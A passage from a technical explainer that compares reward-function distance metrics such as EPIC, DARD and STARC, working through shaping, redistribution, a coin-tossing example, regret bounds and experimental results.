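| Negative of the original | 1.706 | 2 |

The rewards rank in the expected order, but the estimate places the shaped reward, which is equivalent to the original, almost halfway from the original to its opposite. Skalse and colleagues think this is probably because the estimate sums absolute values, so errors in either direction add to the distance. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards.

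Their explanation fits the shaped reward but not −R. Since c is linear, the canonical form of −R is −c(R), so the true distance between R and −R is exactly 2 and the estimate is too small. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both results, because they move any correlation towards 0 and therefore the distance towards √2 ≈ 1.41. The estimates correspond to correlations of about 0.60 instead of 1 for the shaped reward and −0.46 instead of −1 for −R.

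Errors in V are a plausible source. If the network outputs V(s) + e(s), the canonical reward gains the term γE[e(S')] − e(s), which is shaping with the potential e, averaged over successors. The method therefore removes shaping only as accurately as the network learns the potential. In this test the potential was a random linear function of the 11 numbers, and the network had to learn it along with everything else that affects the value.

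These errors did not change the ranking of four very different rewards, but a reader could not have told from a distance of 0.9 alone whether a learned reward was equivalent to the true one or substantially wrong. Anyone using the method could first check the size of the error by measuring the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it.

Reacher is also deterministic, so redistribution there can change only the rewards of impossible transitions. The researchers excluded these by sampling only transitions that the dynamics produce. The test therefore shows how well the method removes shaping in a continuous environment, but gives no evidence about averaging over several possible successors.

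### The dispute over cost

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends EPIC, DARD and STARC for evaluating rewards without training an agent when a data set with true rewards is available. Nyanhongo and colleagues call using the value function V for this purpose "somewhat contradictory", because evaluating a policy can take about as much computation as finding a good one.

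In a small environment, evaluating a random policy is nearly the same computation as finding the best policy. Value iteration, a standard way to find the best policy, repeatedly updates each state's value using the reward and future value of the best action. Evaluating a random policy uses the same update but averages over actions instead of taking the maximum. Each round of either method multiplies the error by at most γ, so reducing the error to 1% of its initial size takes up to 90 rounds with γ = 0.95 and 459 with γ = 0.99. EPIC and DARD don't require these repeated updates.

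Skalse and colleagues reply, in effect, that their method works wherever one can sample transitions and approximate V, which they say covers every environment where reinforcement learning is applicable. Estimating the value of a fixed policy is also easier than finding a good one, since the policy doesn't change during training and success doesn't depend on the agent discovering a rare strategy that earns reward.

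The proof that c is linear also suggests a way to reuse trajectories across rewards. In the proof, V(s) is the sum of the policy's discounted transition counts from s, each multiplied by that transition's reward. The counts depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward, so the same trajectories can serve for every reward under comparison. Evaluating one random policy under ten candidate rewards therefore takes one set of trajectories, whereas training agents on those rewards takes ten separate policy searches. In a large environment, each reward still needs its own estimate of V.

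An appendix to *STARC* suggests computing V in a different, easier environment to save computation. This still removes shaping, but not redistribution, because V then averages rewards over the wrong dynamics. If V were computed for a town where the bus gets stuck half the time, the canonical reward for riding from Home would be 2.14 for the commuter's original reward and 0.27 for the redistributed one.

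Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which rewards are available. Nyanhongo and colleagues assume a fixed set of transitions, with no reward known for any others. VAL needs the reward for every successor that an action could lead to, including those missing from the data, so a faster way to estimate V would not be enough. With a simulator and a learned reward network that accepts any transition, their objection is only about computing time, and the time STARC takes looks reasonable if redistribution matters.

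### Weighting transitions by their probability

A cheaper option is to leave the redistribution in the canonical form and give unlikely transitions less influence on the distance. Skalse and colleagues tested norms of the form

(Σ τ(s,a,s')·|R(s,a,s')|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where τ(s,a,s') is the probability of reaching s' and the sum covers all triples. Impossible transitions get no weight and rare ones get little. No averaging over successors is necessary, because successors drawn from the dynamics already appear in the right proportions.

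For p = 2, the canonical form without the average, R(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s), shows how much redistribution this leaves. For each state and action, its weighted sum of squares equals the square of the VAL reward plus the variance of R(s,a,S') + γV(S') over successors. Redistribution changes only the variance. If the dynamics are deterministic, the variance is zero, so weighting works as well as averaging.

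With random dynamics, part of the redistribution remains. Half the L2 distance between the commuter's original and redistributed rewards is 0.66 if the five possible transitions count equally, 0.52 if they are weighted by probability, and 0 if the rewards are averaged over the dynamics. A rare successor gets little weight, but its reward can change a lot in exchange for a small change elsewhere, as the reward for getting stuck did.

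In Skalse and colleagues' experiment with random environments, weighting the final distance did improve its correlation with regret. For the form without averaging, using L1 norms, the correlation rose from 0.800 to 0.876, about the same as the 0.873 for VAL. But weighting only the length used to divide each reward lowered it to −0.035. A reward with large values on impossible transitions then has a small length, so dividing by it inflates those values, which the unweighted distance counts in full.

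This form still needs V even with weighting. EPIC's canonical form avoids V, but it mixes in the rewards of impossible transitions before the weights apply.

### Differences among inferior policies

Averaging doesn't remove differences that affect only the order of suboptimal policies. For example, when the commuter's reward for walking from Home rises to 9.5, the canonical rewards at Home change from 1.72 and −1.72 to −0.03 and 0.03. The STARC distance between the original and changed rewards is 0.35 with the random policy as π and 0.34 with the policy of always riding. For the three-action rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9), VAL with a random policy subtracts the average over actions, as EPIC does, and gives the same distance of 0.82.

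*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that such pairs exist in every environment except those with one state and two actions. The paper doesn't calculate how far apart they can be, but says the largest distance is likely to be substantial in most environments. In a few cases, the optimal actions determine the whole order. For instance, if two of three actions in a one-state environment are optimal, the third must be worse than both, so all rewards with those optimal actions are at STARC distance 0 from each other.

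## How far the remaining differences distort a distance

In most of the examples so far, leftover redistribution made EPIC give a large distance between rewards that rank all policies identically. EPIC can also give a distance close to zero between rewards that rank policies in exactly opposite orders.

### A coin-tossing game

Before each toss of a fair coin, an agent calls heads or tails. The state is the result of the last toss. The agent gets 1 for a correct call and −1 for a wrong one. It also gets 0.05 for calling heads and −0.05 for calling tails. The first reward averages zero whatever the agent calls, so only the second affects the expected return, and the best policy is always to call heads.

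Two variants of this reward each reverse one part of it. The first reverses the rewards for the bets, so a correct call gets −1 and a wrong call gets +1. The second leaves the bets unchanged but gives the bonus for tails and the penalty for heads.

| Call, result | Original | Bets reversed | Bonus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1.05 | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| Heads, tails | −0.95 | 1.05 | −1.05 |
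| Tails, heads | −1.05 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Tails, tails | 0.95 | −1.05 | 1.05 |
| Average for heads | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average for tails | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Reversing the bets is a redistribution over successor states, so it doesn't change the policy order. Reversing the bonus turns the order upside down.

With uniform distributions, the average reward on leaving either state is zero, so EPIC's canonical form leaves all three rewards unchanged. If θ is the angle between two canonical rewards, the EPIC distance is sin(θ/2). The angle between the original reward and the variant with reversed bets is 174.3°, so their distance is 0.999. For the variant with the reversed bonus, the angle is 5.7° and the distance is 0.05. The first distance should be close to 0 and the second close to 1.

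Impossible transitions don't contribute to this, because either result can follow any call. DARD and SRRD give the same two distances as EPIC, since all the averages in their formulas are zero too. A STARC distance averages over the toss first. This leaves 0.05 for calling heads and −0.05 for calling tails under the original reward, so the distances are 0 and 1.

### How the two parts combine

Any reward without shaping can be split into a part that affects behavior and a harmless part at right angles to it. In the game, these are the bonus and the bets. Suppose two rewards both have a behavioral part of size b and a harmless part of size h, where size means the root mean square over the coverage distribution. Because the parts are at right angles, the correlation between the rewards is a weighted average of the correlations between their parts. The squared EPIC distance is then a weighted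 average too:

D² = w·D_b² + (1 − w)·D_h², with w = b²/(b² + h²).

D_b is the distance between the behavioral parts alone, and D_h the distance between the harmless parts alone. In the game, w is 0.0025, so the bets almost completely determine the distance. The table shows what happens with other stakes:

| Stake divided by bonus | Distance with bets reversed (same policy order) | Distance with bonus reversed (opposite order) |
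|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

When the stake equals the bonus, a reward with the same policy order and a reward with the opposite order are equally far away.

If the harmless parts are unrelated, rather than equal or opposite, D_h is 0.71. With a stake of 20 times the bonus, the distance then lies between 0.706 and 0.708 whatever the behavioral parts are, so it gives almost no information about behavior.

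Which error is more likely depends on how a program learned the reward. Demonstrations don't reveal the harmless part, so the measured distance between a reward inferred from them and the true reward is likely to be too large. Training on reward labels risks a distance that is too small. A network that learned the bets perfectly but reversed the bonus would explain 99% of the variance in the labels, yet an agent trained on its output would always make the worse call.

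### EPIC's regret bound

Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits regret, which seems to conflict with the coin game. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for the rewards R_A and R_B. Their theorem is

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K·‖R_A‖·D/(1 − γ),

where J_A is the expected return under R_A, ‖R_A‖ is the size of R_A, and D is the EPIC distance. The constant K describes how well the coverage distribution covers the two policies: at every time step, each transition's probability under either policy must be at most K times its probability under the coverage distribution.

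The bound combines several simpler ones. At each time step, a policy's expected rewards under two reward functions differ by at most K times the average absolute difference between the functions. Summing over time with discounting gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and regret involves two such differences, one for each policy, so the factor becomes 2K/(1 − γ). The average absolute difference is no larger than the root mean square difference, which is 2D when both canonical rewards are scaled to length one. Converting back to the units of R_A multiplies the bound by at most four times the size of R_A, because the canonical form is a sum of four terms, each no larger than R_A. Multiplying 2, 2 and 4 gives the constant 16 in the bound.

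In the coin game with γ = 0.9, always calling heads has an expected return of 0.5 and always calling tails has −0.5. An agent that learned the reversed bonus therefore has a regret of 1, the difference in expected return between the best and worst policies. If the first state is random and the coverage distribution is uniform, K is 2. Since ‖R_A‖·D is 0.05, the bound is 16·2·0.05/0.1 = 16. The theorem holds, but its bound is 16 times the largest possible regret.

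Skalse and colleagues extended the theorem from optimal policies to any two policies π₁ and π₂ such that π₂'s return under R₂ is at least as high as π₁'s. Switching from π₁ to π₂ then lowers the return under R₁ by at most a constant times ‖R₁‖·D, with the same constant for all dynamics. They also proved that no such bound holds relative to the range of returns, which is the difference between the best and worst policies' returns. Their proof takes a behavioral reward and its negative, scales both close to zero, and adds the same large harmless reward to each. The EPIC distance approaches zero, but the regret remains equal to the full range. The coin game with its bonus reversed is an example, and making the bonus smaller brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero.

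Skalse and colleagues left open whether the DARD distance limits regret, and the game also provides a partial answer. DARD gives the same distances as EPIC here, so it cannot bound regret relative to the range of returns either.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a reward distance d should have in a given environment. It is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

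J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁,R₂).

The left side is the loss under R₁ from switching to a policy that does at least as well under R₂, and the bracket is the range of returns under R₁. If a distance is sound, a small value guarantees that no such switch lowers the return under R₁ by more than a small fraction of that range.

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

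J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁,R₂).

If the distance is large, then some approved switch must cause a large loss. The definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be 0 if each ranks all policies as equally good. EPIC isn't complete, because it gives a positive distance between the two rewards in the two-state example, which rank all policies in the same order.

All STARC metrics are sound and complete. The proof of soundness begins like the proof of EPIC's bound. If two standardized rewards are close, every policy has nearly the same return under both, so switching to a policy that is at least as good under one loses little return under the other. The proofs differ when this loss is converted back to the original units, which multiplies it by the size of the canonical reward. A STARC canonical form has no terms that leave the comparison between policies unchanged,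 so its size is at most a constant times the range of returns. EPIC's canonical form still contains the bets, which add to its size but not to the range.

Completeness follows from the geometry of the discounted visit counts. The visit counts of all policies form a polytope that contains a small ball, and each reward defines a direction in the surrounding space. If the directions of R₁ and R₂ are less than 90° apart, crossing the ball at right angles to R₂'s direction keeps the return under R₂ the same but changes the return under R₁ by an amount proportional to the sine of the angle. If they are more than 90° apart, moving directly against R₁'s direction lowers the return under R₁ without lowering the return under R₂.

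Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, but these factors depend on the environment and can be large. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics, which is true of the form of the guarantee but not necessarily of the size of the constants.

Suppose an agent makes one choice at the start of a run and another only in an emergency, which happens in one run in 1,000 regardless of the first choice. Rewards are not discounted. If the two options in each choice have canonical rewards of 1 and −1, reversing the emergency rewards gives a STARC distance of 0.71 when all transitions count equally. But an agent trained on the changed reward loses only 0.1% of the range between the best and worst expected returns. If the canonical rewards at the start are instead 0.05 and −0.05, reversing only those gives a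 distance of 0.05, but the agent loses 98% of the range.

These are the same two errors as in the coin game, with a rare decision in place of the bets, but here they have a limit. If the rewards at the start shrink well below 0.001, the emergency accounts for most of the range, and reversing the first choice loses only a small part of that range. Giving less weight to states the agent seldom visits would reduce both errors.

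Soundness and completeness also concern every pair of policies, including ones that a well-trained agent would never use. The three-action rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) have a STARC distance of 0.82, so completeness requires that some switch between policies loses value under the first reward without losing any under the second. For example, a policy that takes the first action 90% of the time and the second otherwise earns 0.9 per step under the second reward, the same as always taking the third action. Switching from that policy to always taking the third action loses 0.99 per step under the first reward, out of a range of 1. An agent that finds the best action under the second reward loses nothing, because that action is also the best under the first. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more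 permissive distances.

### Which yardstick for regret is right

The two theorems about EPIC have different conclusions because they use different scales for regret. Skalse and colleagues argue for measuring regret against the range of returns. On that scale, a policy that loses nearly everything a better choice could have gained has a large loss, even if the individual rewards are much larger than the amount lost.

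The coin game supports them. On a single toss, calling tails instead of heads gives up a bonus worth 0.1 on average, which is hardly noticeable next to a bet of 1. Over 10,000 tosses, the lost bonuses add up to 1,000, while wins and losses on the bets largely cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only 100.

The size of the reward is more practical to calculate, though, because it requires only the reward function and a coverage distribution, while the range of returns requires finding the best and worst policies in a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues wanted a bound that would also hold in unseen environments, where the range is unknown. In the coin game, the distance of 0.05 is misleading on its own, but anyone who also calculated their theorem's bound would have seen the problem, since a bound of 16 is useless when returns vary by only 1.

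They also said that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and argued that no reward distance can do so in arbitrary environments. In their example, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. This argument is correct only for rewards that depend on states and not on actions. The coin game has the same random dynamics, but its policies earn different amounts because the bonus depends on the call. The argument doesn't contradict the completeness of STARC metrics, because those metrics use the dynamics of one environment and have constants specific to it.

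In a known environment, the range between the best and worst policies' returns is a better measure than the size of the reward, because redistribution can change that size without changing what the agent can gain or lose. The range can still exaggerate a difference when none of the available choices matters much. If the reward is in dollars and the best and worst policies differ by one cent, losing the whole range is not a serious problem.

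### EPIC's own experiments

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) correlates the total returns of recorded episodes. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches for the shaped and rescaled version of one reward that lies closest to the other.

In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the center. One reward gives 1 near the center, and another is a shaped version of it, so the correct distance between them is 0. EPIC gave a distance below 0.001. NPEC gave up to 0.58 because its search didn't find the best match, and ERC gave up to 0.56 because shaping changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on its starting state. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons among five rewards in 17 seconds, whereas training agents on those rewards would have taken about four hours.

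The main test used PointMaze, in which a point has to move around a wall to a goal. The researchers learned one reward from reward labels, one from preferences, and two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy against each other. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which is identical to the true reward except that it pays more near a false goal on the other side of the wall. They measured each reward's EPIC distance to the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained agents on each reward with nine random seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better:

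| Reward | Distance: random | Distance: expert | Distance: mixture | Return: original maze | Return: new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
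| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the two learned rewards that work from the two that don't. The AIRL results are especially useful because the policies trained alongside those rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so someone who judged the rewards by those policies would have accepted them. The EPIC distance also closely followed regret during training, when the rewards were still incomplete.

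Mirage has a smaller distance than any learned reward unless the coverage distribution includes the false goal, which the random policy rarely visits and the expert almost never does. The researchers also tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions. When they confined a random policy to a small square away from the goal, the distance for the reward learned from labels rose from 0.036 to 0.705, which was higher than the distance for the reward learned from preferences.

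This is good evidence that EPIC can detect a failed reward, but weak evidence about finer differences, because the returns fall into two groups, near −5 and below −20. Agents trained on the preference reward did better in the new maze than agents trained on the true reward, so part of the variation must come from training. The experiments also provide little evidence about redistribution. Large harmless differences like those in the coin game had little chance to arise, because each action has only one possible result in the deterministic physics simulator and the true reward in PointMaze doesn't depend on the next state.

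### The test in random environments

Skalse and colleagues ran a test in which actions have random results. They generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, and about five likely successors for each state and action. In each environment they drew pairs of random rewards, mostly by sampling an independent normal value for each of the 4,096 transitions. They made some rewards sparse, and they rescaled, shifted or shaped others at random.

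Two such rewards are almost always unrelated, which would leave little variation to measure. The researchers therefore moved from the first reward towards the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the reward at each step. With 192 environments, 16 pairs in each and 16 steps per pair, this gave 49,152 comparisons. For each comparison, they found the optimal policy under both rewards and averaged the two regrets, each as a fraction of the range of returns. They then correlated regret with 223 measures (counting regret itself). The other measures combined six treatments of shaping and redistribution with various norms for the scale and the distance.

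With the ordinary L2 norm, the results show how much each step of the procedure contributes:

| What the distance removes | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.304 |
| Scale | 0.618 |
| Scale and shaping (EPIC) | 0.778 |
| Scale and shaping (DARD) | 0.782 |
| Scale, shaping and redistribution (STARC with VAL) | 0.856 |

EPIC leaves about 39% of the variance in regret unexplained and VAL about 27%, based on the squared correlations. VAL also did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations of norms, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular choice of norms.

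VAL's correlation is well below 1 partly because regret here concerns only optimal policies, while the STARC distance also depends on the order of suboptimal ones. The researchers also estimated returns from 32 simulated episodes per policy, which adds noise.

The choice of norms can matter more than the removal of redistribution:

| Canonical form | L2 norm | Best norms | Worst norms |
|---|---|---|---|
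| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

The last column leaves out distances that skip the scaling step. VAL does best with the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values. Weighting the L1 or L2 norm by transition probabilities makes no difference to VAL, because its canonical reward is the same for every successor and the probabilities add up to 1. The best combinations for EPIC and DARD all use some weighting, which brings DARD within 0.012 of VAL. Such small gaps mean little, because the best norms were chosen using the same data that the comparison reports. Skalse and colleagues call their experiments indicative but not conclusive about which version works best.

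### Why the gap is so modest

EPIC's correlation of 0.778 seems surprisingly high, since only 96 of the 4,096 dimensions affect the policy order in these environments. The way the researchers generated the rewards probably explains it.

Each comparison is between a reward R₁ and a mixture (1 − t)·R₁ + t·R₂. Moving from R₁ to the mixture changes the behavioral part and the harmless part by the same fraction t. If R₁ and R₂ are unrelated and equally large, the EPIC distance is about 0.16 at t = 0.25, 0.38 at t = 0.5 and 0.71 at t = 1. The distance between the behavioral parts follows almost the same curve. The EPIC distance can therefore be used to predict regret even when it reflects t through the harmless dimensions, which have no effect on regret.

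The advantage of VAL comes from deviations around this curve. The correlation between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.1 in 96 dimensions, but only about 0.016 in 4,000. Two rewards can therefore agree on behavior somewhat more or less than the value of t suggests, and only a distance limited to the behavioral dimensions reflects this. The test contains no pairs like those in the coin game, where one part changes and the other stays the same.

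In 2025, Nyanhongo and colleagues described STARC's correlation with regret as only "marginally tighter" than EPIC's and DARD's. That is a little harsh, since removing redistribution reduced the unexplained variance by about a third. Their own experiments didn't include STARC, so they can't show whether the description is fair. Nyanhongo and colleagues also proved an upper bound on regret for SRRD. Since SRRD gives a distance of 0.05 for the reversed bonus, and less for a smaller bonus, that bound can't be relative to the range of returns either.

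Errors in learned rewards are unlikely to be spread as evenly as those in the random mixtures. Suppose the true reward in one of the 32-state environments is random, and a program learns its behavioral part exactly from unlimited demonstrations. If the harmless part of the learned reward is equally large but unrelated to the harmless part of the true reward, the two rewards have a correlation of about 96/4,064, or 0.024, and an EPIC distance of about 0.70. If the program sets the harmless part to zero, the EPIC distance is still about 0.65. The STARC distance is 0 in both cases. A completely unrelated reward would have an EPIC distance of 0.71.

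## When the dynamics change

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 or accept a gamble with two possible outcomes, either of which ends the episode. Under R₁, the first outcome gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0.1. R₂ swaps these rewards. If the outcomes are equally likely, the gamble has an expected reward of 0.55 under both functions, so the swap redistributes reward between the outcomes without changing the best choice, which is to gamble.

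Now suppose the first outcome has probability 0.9. The gamble is worth 0.9·1 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.91 under R₁ but only 0.9·0.1 + 0.1·1 = 0.19 under R₂. If R₁ is the true reward, an agent trained on R₂ takes the sure 0.5, which is now the worst choice.

If the first outcome has probability p, the gamble is worth 0.1 + 0.9p under R₁ and 1 − 0.9p under R₂. Both values exceed the sure option's 0.5 only when p is between 4/9 and 5/9. A STARC metric, which averages over the dynamics, gives a distance of 0 inside that range and 1 outside it. EPIC doesn't use p, so its distance is the same for every p. This distance is about 0.74 with γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions over the start and the two final states, if the sure option gives a reward of 0.5 in either final state and all other transitions give 0.

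The coin-tossing game is even more sensitive to the odds. A bet of 1 on a coin that lands heads 53% of the time gains 0.06 on average, which is more than the bonus of 0.05. The best call then depends on the bets:

| Probability of heads | Best call: original | Bets reversed | Bonus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | Tails | Heads | Tails |
| 0.50 | Heads | Heads | Tails |
| 0.53 | Heads | Tails | Heads |

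EPIC's distances of 0.999 for the reversed bets and 0.05 for the reversed bonus are badly wrong for a fair coin, but about right for a coin whose bias exceeds 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Someone who doesn't know which coin the agent will face therefore has a good reason to use a distance that still counts redistribution.

### The transfer theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove in their *Invariance* paper how little one environment can guarantee about another. Take any reward R₁, any two dynamics τ₁ and τ₂, and any function L that assigns a number to each state and action. Then some reward R₂ differs from R₁ only by redistribution under τ₁ and satisfies

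E[R₂(s,a,S')] = L(s,a), where S' follows τ₂,

for every s and a whose successor probabilities differ between τ₁ and τ₂.

The proof solves two linear equations for each state and action, as in the earlier argument that no useful distance can ignore redistribution in every environment. For the gamble, suppose the payments x and y must average 0.55 at even odds and 10 at odds of 90:10. Then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.55 and 0.9x + 0.1y = 10, so x ≈ 12.36 and y ≈ −11.26.

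If the dynamics change for every state and action, L could be the negative of the true average reward. The resulting R₂ ranks all policies correctly in the old environment but in reverse order in the new one.

This matters for any program that learns a reward from data unaffected by redistribution. For instance, R₁ and R₂ fit demonstrations from a softmax agent in a simulator equally well, even if the demonstrations are unlimited. If the real world's dynamics differ from the simulator's for enough states and actions, the demonstrations place essentially no limit on how the learned reward ranks policies in the real world. Noisy comparisons of trajectory pieces don't have this problem, but they don't constrain the reward on transitions that are impossible in the simulator, some of which may be possible in the real world.

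The theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards, though, and a small change in the dynamics can do much harm only when the rewards are large. Suppose the odds shift from 50:50 to 51:49. For the gamble's value to fall from 0.55 to 0.45, its two rewards have to be −4.45 and 5.55, which are 10 apart. In general, moving a probability δ from some successors to others changes the average reward by at most δ times the spread, which is the largest reward among those successors minus the smallest. A learning program that keeps this spread small therefore has some protection against small errors in the simulator. In the original gamble the spread is 0.9, and R₁ and R₂ agree on the best choice until the probabilities move by about 0.056.

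### Rewards that ignore the successor

Skalse and colleagues point out that their result relies on rewards that depend on the successor state. A reward that depends only on states and actions can't be redistributed across successor states, but it has a milder version of the same problem. Shaping it and then averaging over successor states turns r(s,a) into r(s,a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s), where the expectation is taken under the old dynamics.

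In the two-state environment, for example, the reward r gives 0.55 for taking a₁ in s₁ and nothing otherwise, while r' gives −1 for a₂ in s₁, 0.45 for a₁ in s₂ and nothing otherwise. Both rank all policies identically under the original dynamics, but their best plans differ if a₁ always leads to s₂ and a₂ always leads to s₁. Under r, the best plan then alternates between the states, receives 0.55 on every second step, and has a value of 0.55/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.89 from s₁. Under r', the best plan moves to s₂ and takes a₁ there forever, which has a value of only 0.55 under r.

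An extreme case is λ log π(a|s), the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when the value function is zero everywhere. An agent that maximizes this reward plus the entropy bonus reproduces the demonstrator's action probabilities under any dynamics, because every state is worth zero. It would keep using those probabilities even in an environment where the demonstrator would have acted differently.

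*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) studies learners whose dynamics differ from the expert's. It avoids such rewards by making the reward depend only on the state. The paper argues that the quality of an action depends on the dynamics, so a reward for the action itself should not carry over to another environment.

Requiring rewards to depend only on the state rules out λ log π(a|s), unless the demonstrator chooses all actions with equal probability in every state, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the gamble example. Suppose the gamble leads to one of two final states, which pay 1 and 0.1, and the sure option leads to a third, which pays 0.5. Swapping the 1 and the 0.1 still makes no difference at even odds but reverses the best choice at 90:10.

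### What the necessity theorem covers

Adding potential shaping to a reward leaves its optimal policies unchanged under all dynamics. The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers the case where someone adds a term F(s,a,s') without knowing the reward or the dynamics. If F is not potential shaping, there are dynamics and a reward R for which optimizing R + F gives a policy that is suboptimal under R. People often summarize the theorem more broadly, as showing that only potential shaping and positive scaling preserve optimal policies under all dynamics.

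According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the rewards that shaping adds around any loop of states must sum to zero when there is no discounting. Otherwise, an agent could go round the loop to collect them, or would avoid a loop it should take.

The original proof assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* strengthens the result by allowing some knowledge of the dynamics, given as a list of transitions that might be possible. An addition is safe if it preserves the optimal policies for every reward and for all dynamics that use only transitions on the list. The paper proves that potential shaping is still the only safe addition if the list has "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever a state has two possible successors, one action might lead to the first and a different action might lead to the second. A grid satisfies this condition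 even if the designer knows that the agent can't jump across it and is unsure only about where the walls are or how often a move slips.

Under these conditions, the reward functions can differ only by shaping. To see why, assume a finite environment where the agent can start in any state and every state has at least two actions.

1. Let R be zero everywhere. All policies are then optimal, so they must all remain optimal after someone adds F. Under any fixed deterministic dynamics, F therefore gives all policies the same value V(s) from each state. If a leads from s to s', the Bellman equation gives F(s,a,s') = V(s) − γV(s').
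2. Change the dynamics so that a leads from s to some other state s'' on the list. Policies that never take a in s earn the same as before, so V doesn't change. Therefore F(s,a,s'') = V(s) − γV(s'').
3. Repeating this for every transition on the list shows that F is shaping with the potential −V.

The argument requires a second action only in states where some action can lead to more than one next state. This condition is slightly weaker than distinguishing actions.

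The second step fails if the designer knows the odds. At even odds, subtracting 0.9 from the first outcome of the gamble and adding 0.9 to the second is safe for every reward, although it isn't shaping. A list of possible transitions can't express this knowledge because it doesn't include probabilities.

The first step requires F to be safe for every reward, including zero. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that two particular rewards differ only by shaping and scale if they lead to the same behavior under all dynamics.

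### Two rewards that agree under all dynamics

The two-state pair from *STARC* is an example of this gap. Both rewards give positive reward only for taking a₁ in s₁. R₁ gives 1 for staying in s₁ and 0.1 for moving to s₂, and R₂ gives the reverse. They therefore rank all policies identically whatever the dynamics. If a₁ keeps the agent in s₁ with probability p, the expected reward for taking it there is 0.1 + 0.9p under R₁ and 1 − 0.9p under R₂, the same two values as for the gamble.

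At p = 0.9, the averages are 0.91 and 0.19, so R₂ differs from R₁ by a scale factor of about 0.21 and a redistribution. At any other p, the rewards still differ by a scale factor and a redistribution, but the factor changes. Because no single factor works for all dynamics, a distance that removes only shaping and scale separates the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove this for every distance built like EPIC, whatever norms it uses.

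The smaller reward value has to be positive and different from 1. If it were zero and a₁ always led from s₁ to s₂, all policies would be equal under R₁ but not under R₂. If it were 1, R₁ and R₂ would be identical.

The example depends on only one state-action pair having a reward. Suppose both reward functions also give 0.5 for taking a₂ in s₁, and both actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities. The agent then faces the earlier gamble in s₁, and at odds of 90:10 the two reward functions lead to different choices. Most tasks have rewards for more than one state-action pair, so EPIC's error on pairs of reward functions like these probably matters much less in practice than its failure to ignore redistribution under known dynamics.

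### Which dynamics to measure with

A distance can ignore the dynamics, use those of one environment, or combine the results for several. For the gamble and the two-state pair, these choices give the following distances:

| Rewards | EPIC | STARC at even odds | STARC at 90:10 | Larger of the two STARC distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble | 0.74 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The two-state pair | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

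EPIC gives nearly the same distance for two rewards that disagree at most odds as for two that never disagree.

Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment in which the reward will be used, even if the program learned it elsewhere. This works when that environment is available for testing, but it doesn't help someone who has to approve a reward before knowing where others will use it.

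If the possible environments are known, one can calculate a STARC distance in each and take the largest. This maximum is also a pseudometric, and it is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically in every one of these environments. The regret guarantee holds in each environment, because the maximum is at least as large as the distance there. This method requires a separate value function for each reward in each environment, and it gives no guarantee for environments that weren't included.

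Averaging the distance over environments gives a less strict measure than taking the maximum. If p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the average distance for the gamble is 0.44, while the largest is 1. The average suits someone who cares about typical performance and can say how likely each environment is.

Calculating a single distance under averaged dynamics can completely hide a disagreement between two rewards. Suppose the odds are either 90:10 or 10:90, with equal probability. They average to even odds, which gives a distance of 0, although the two rewards disagree in both cases. The calculation is correct only for an agent that has to choose without knowing which odds apply.

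When no list is available, EPIC is still useful because its regret bound holds under all dynamics, though the bound is only relative to the size of the reward.

### Learning from several environments

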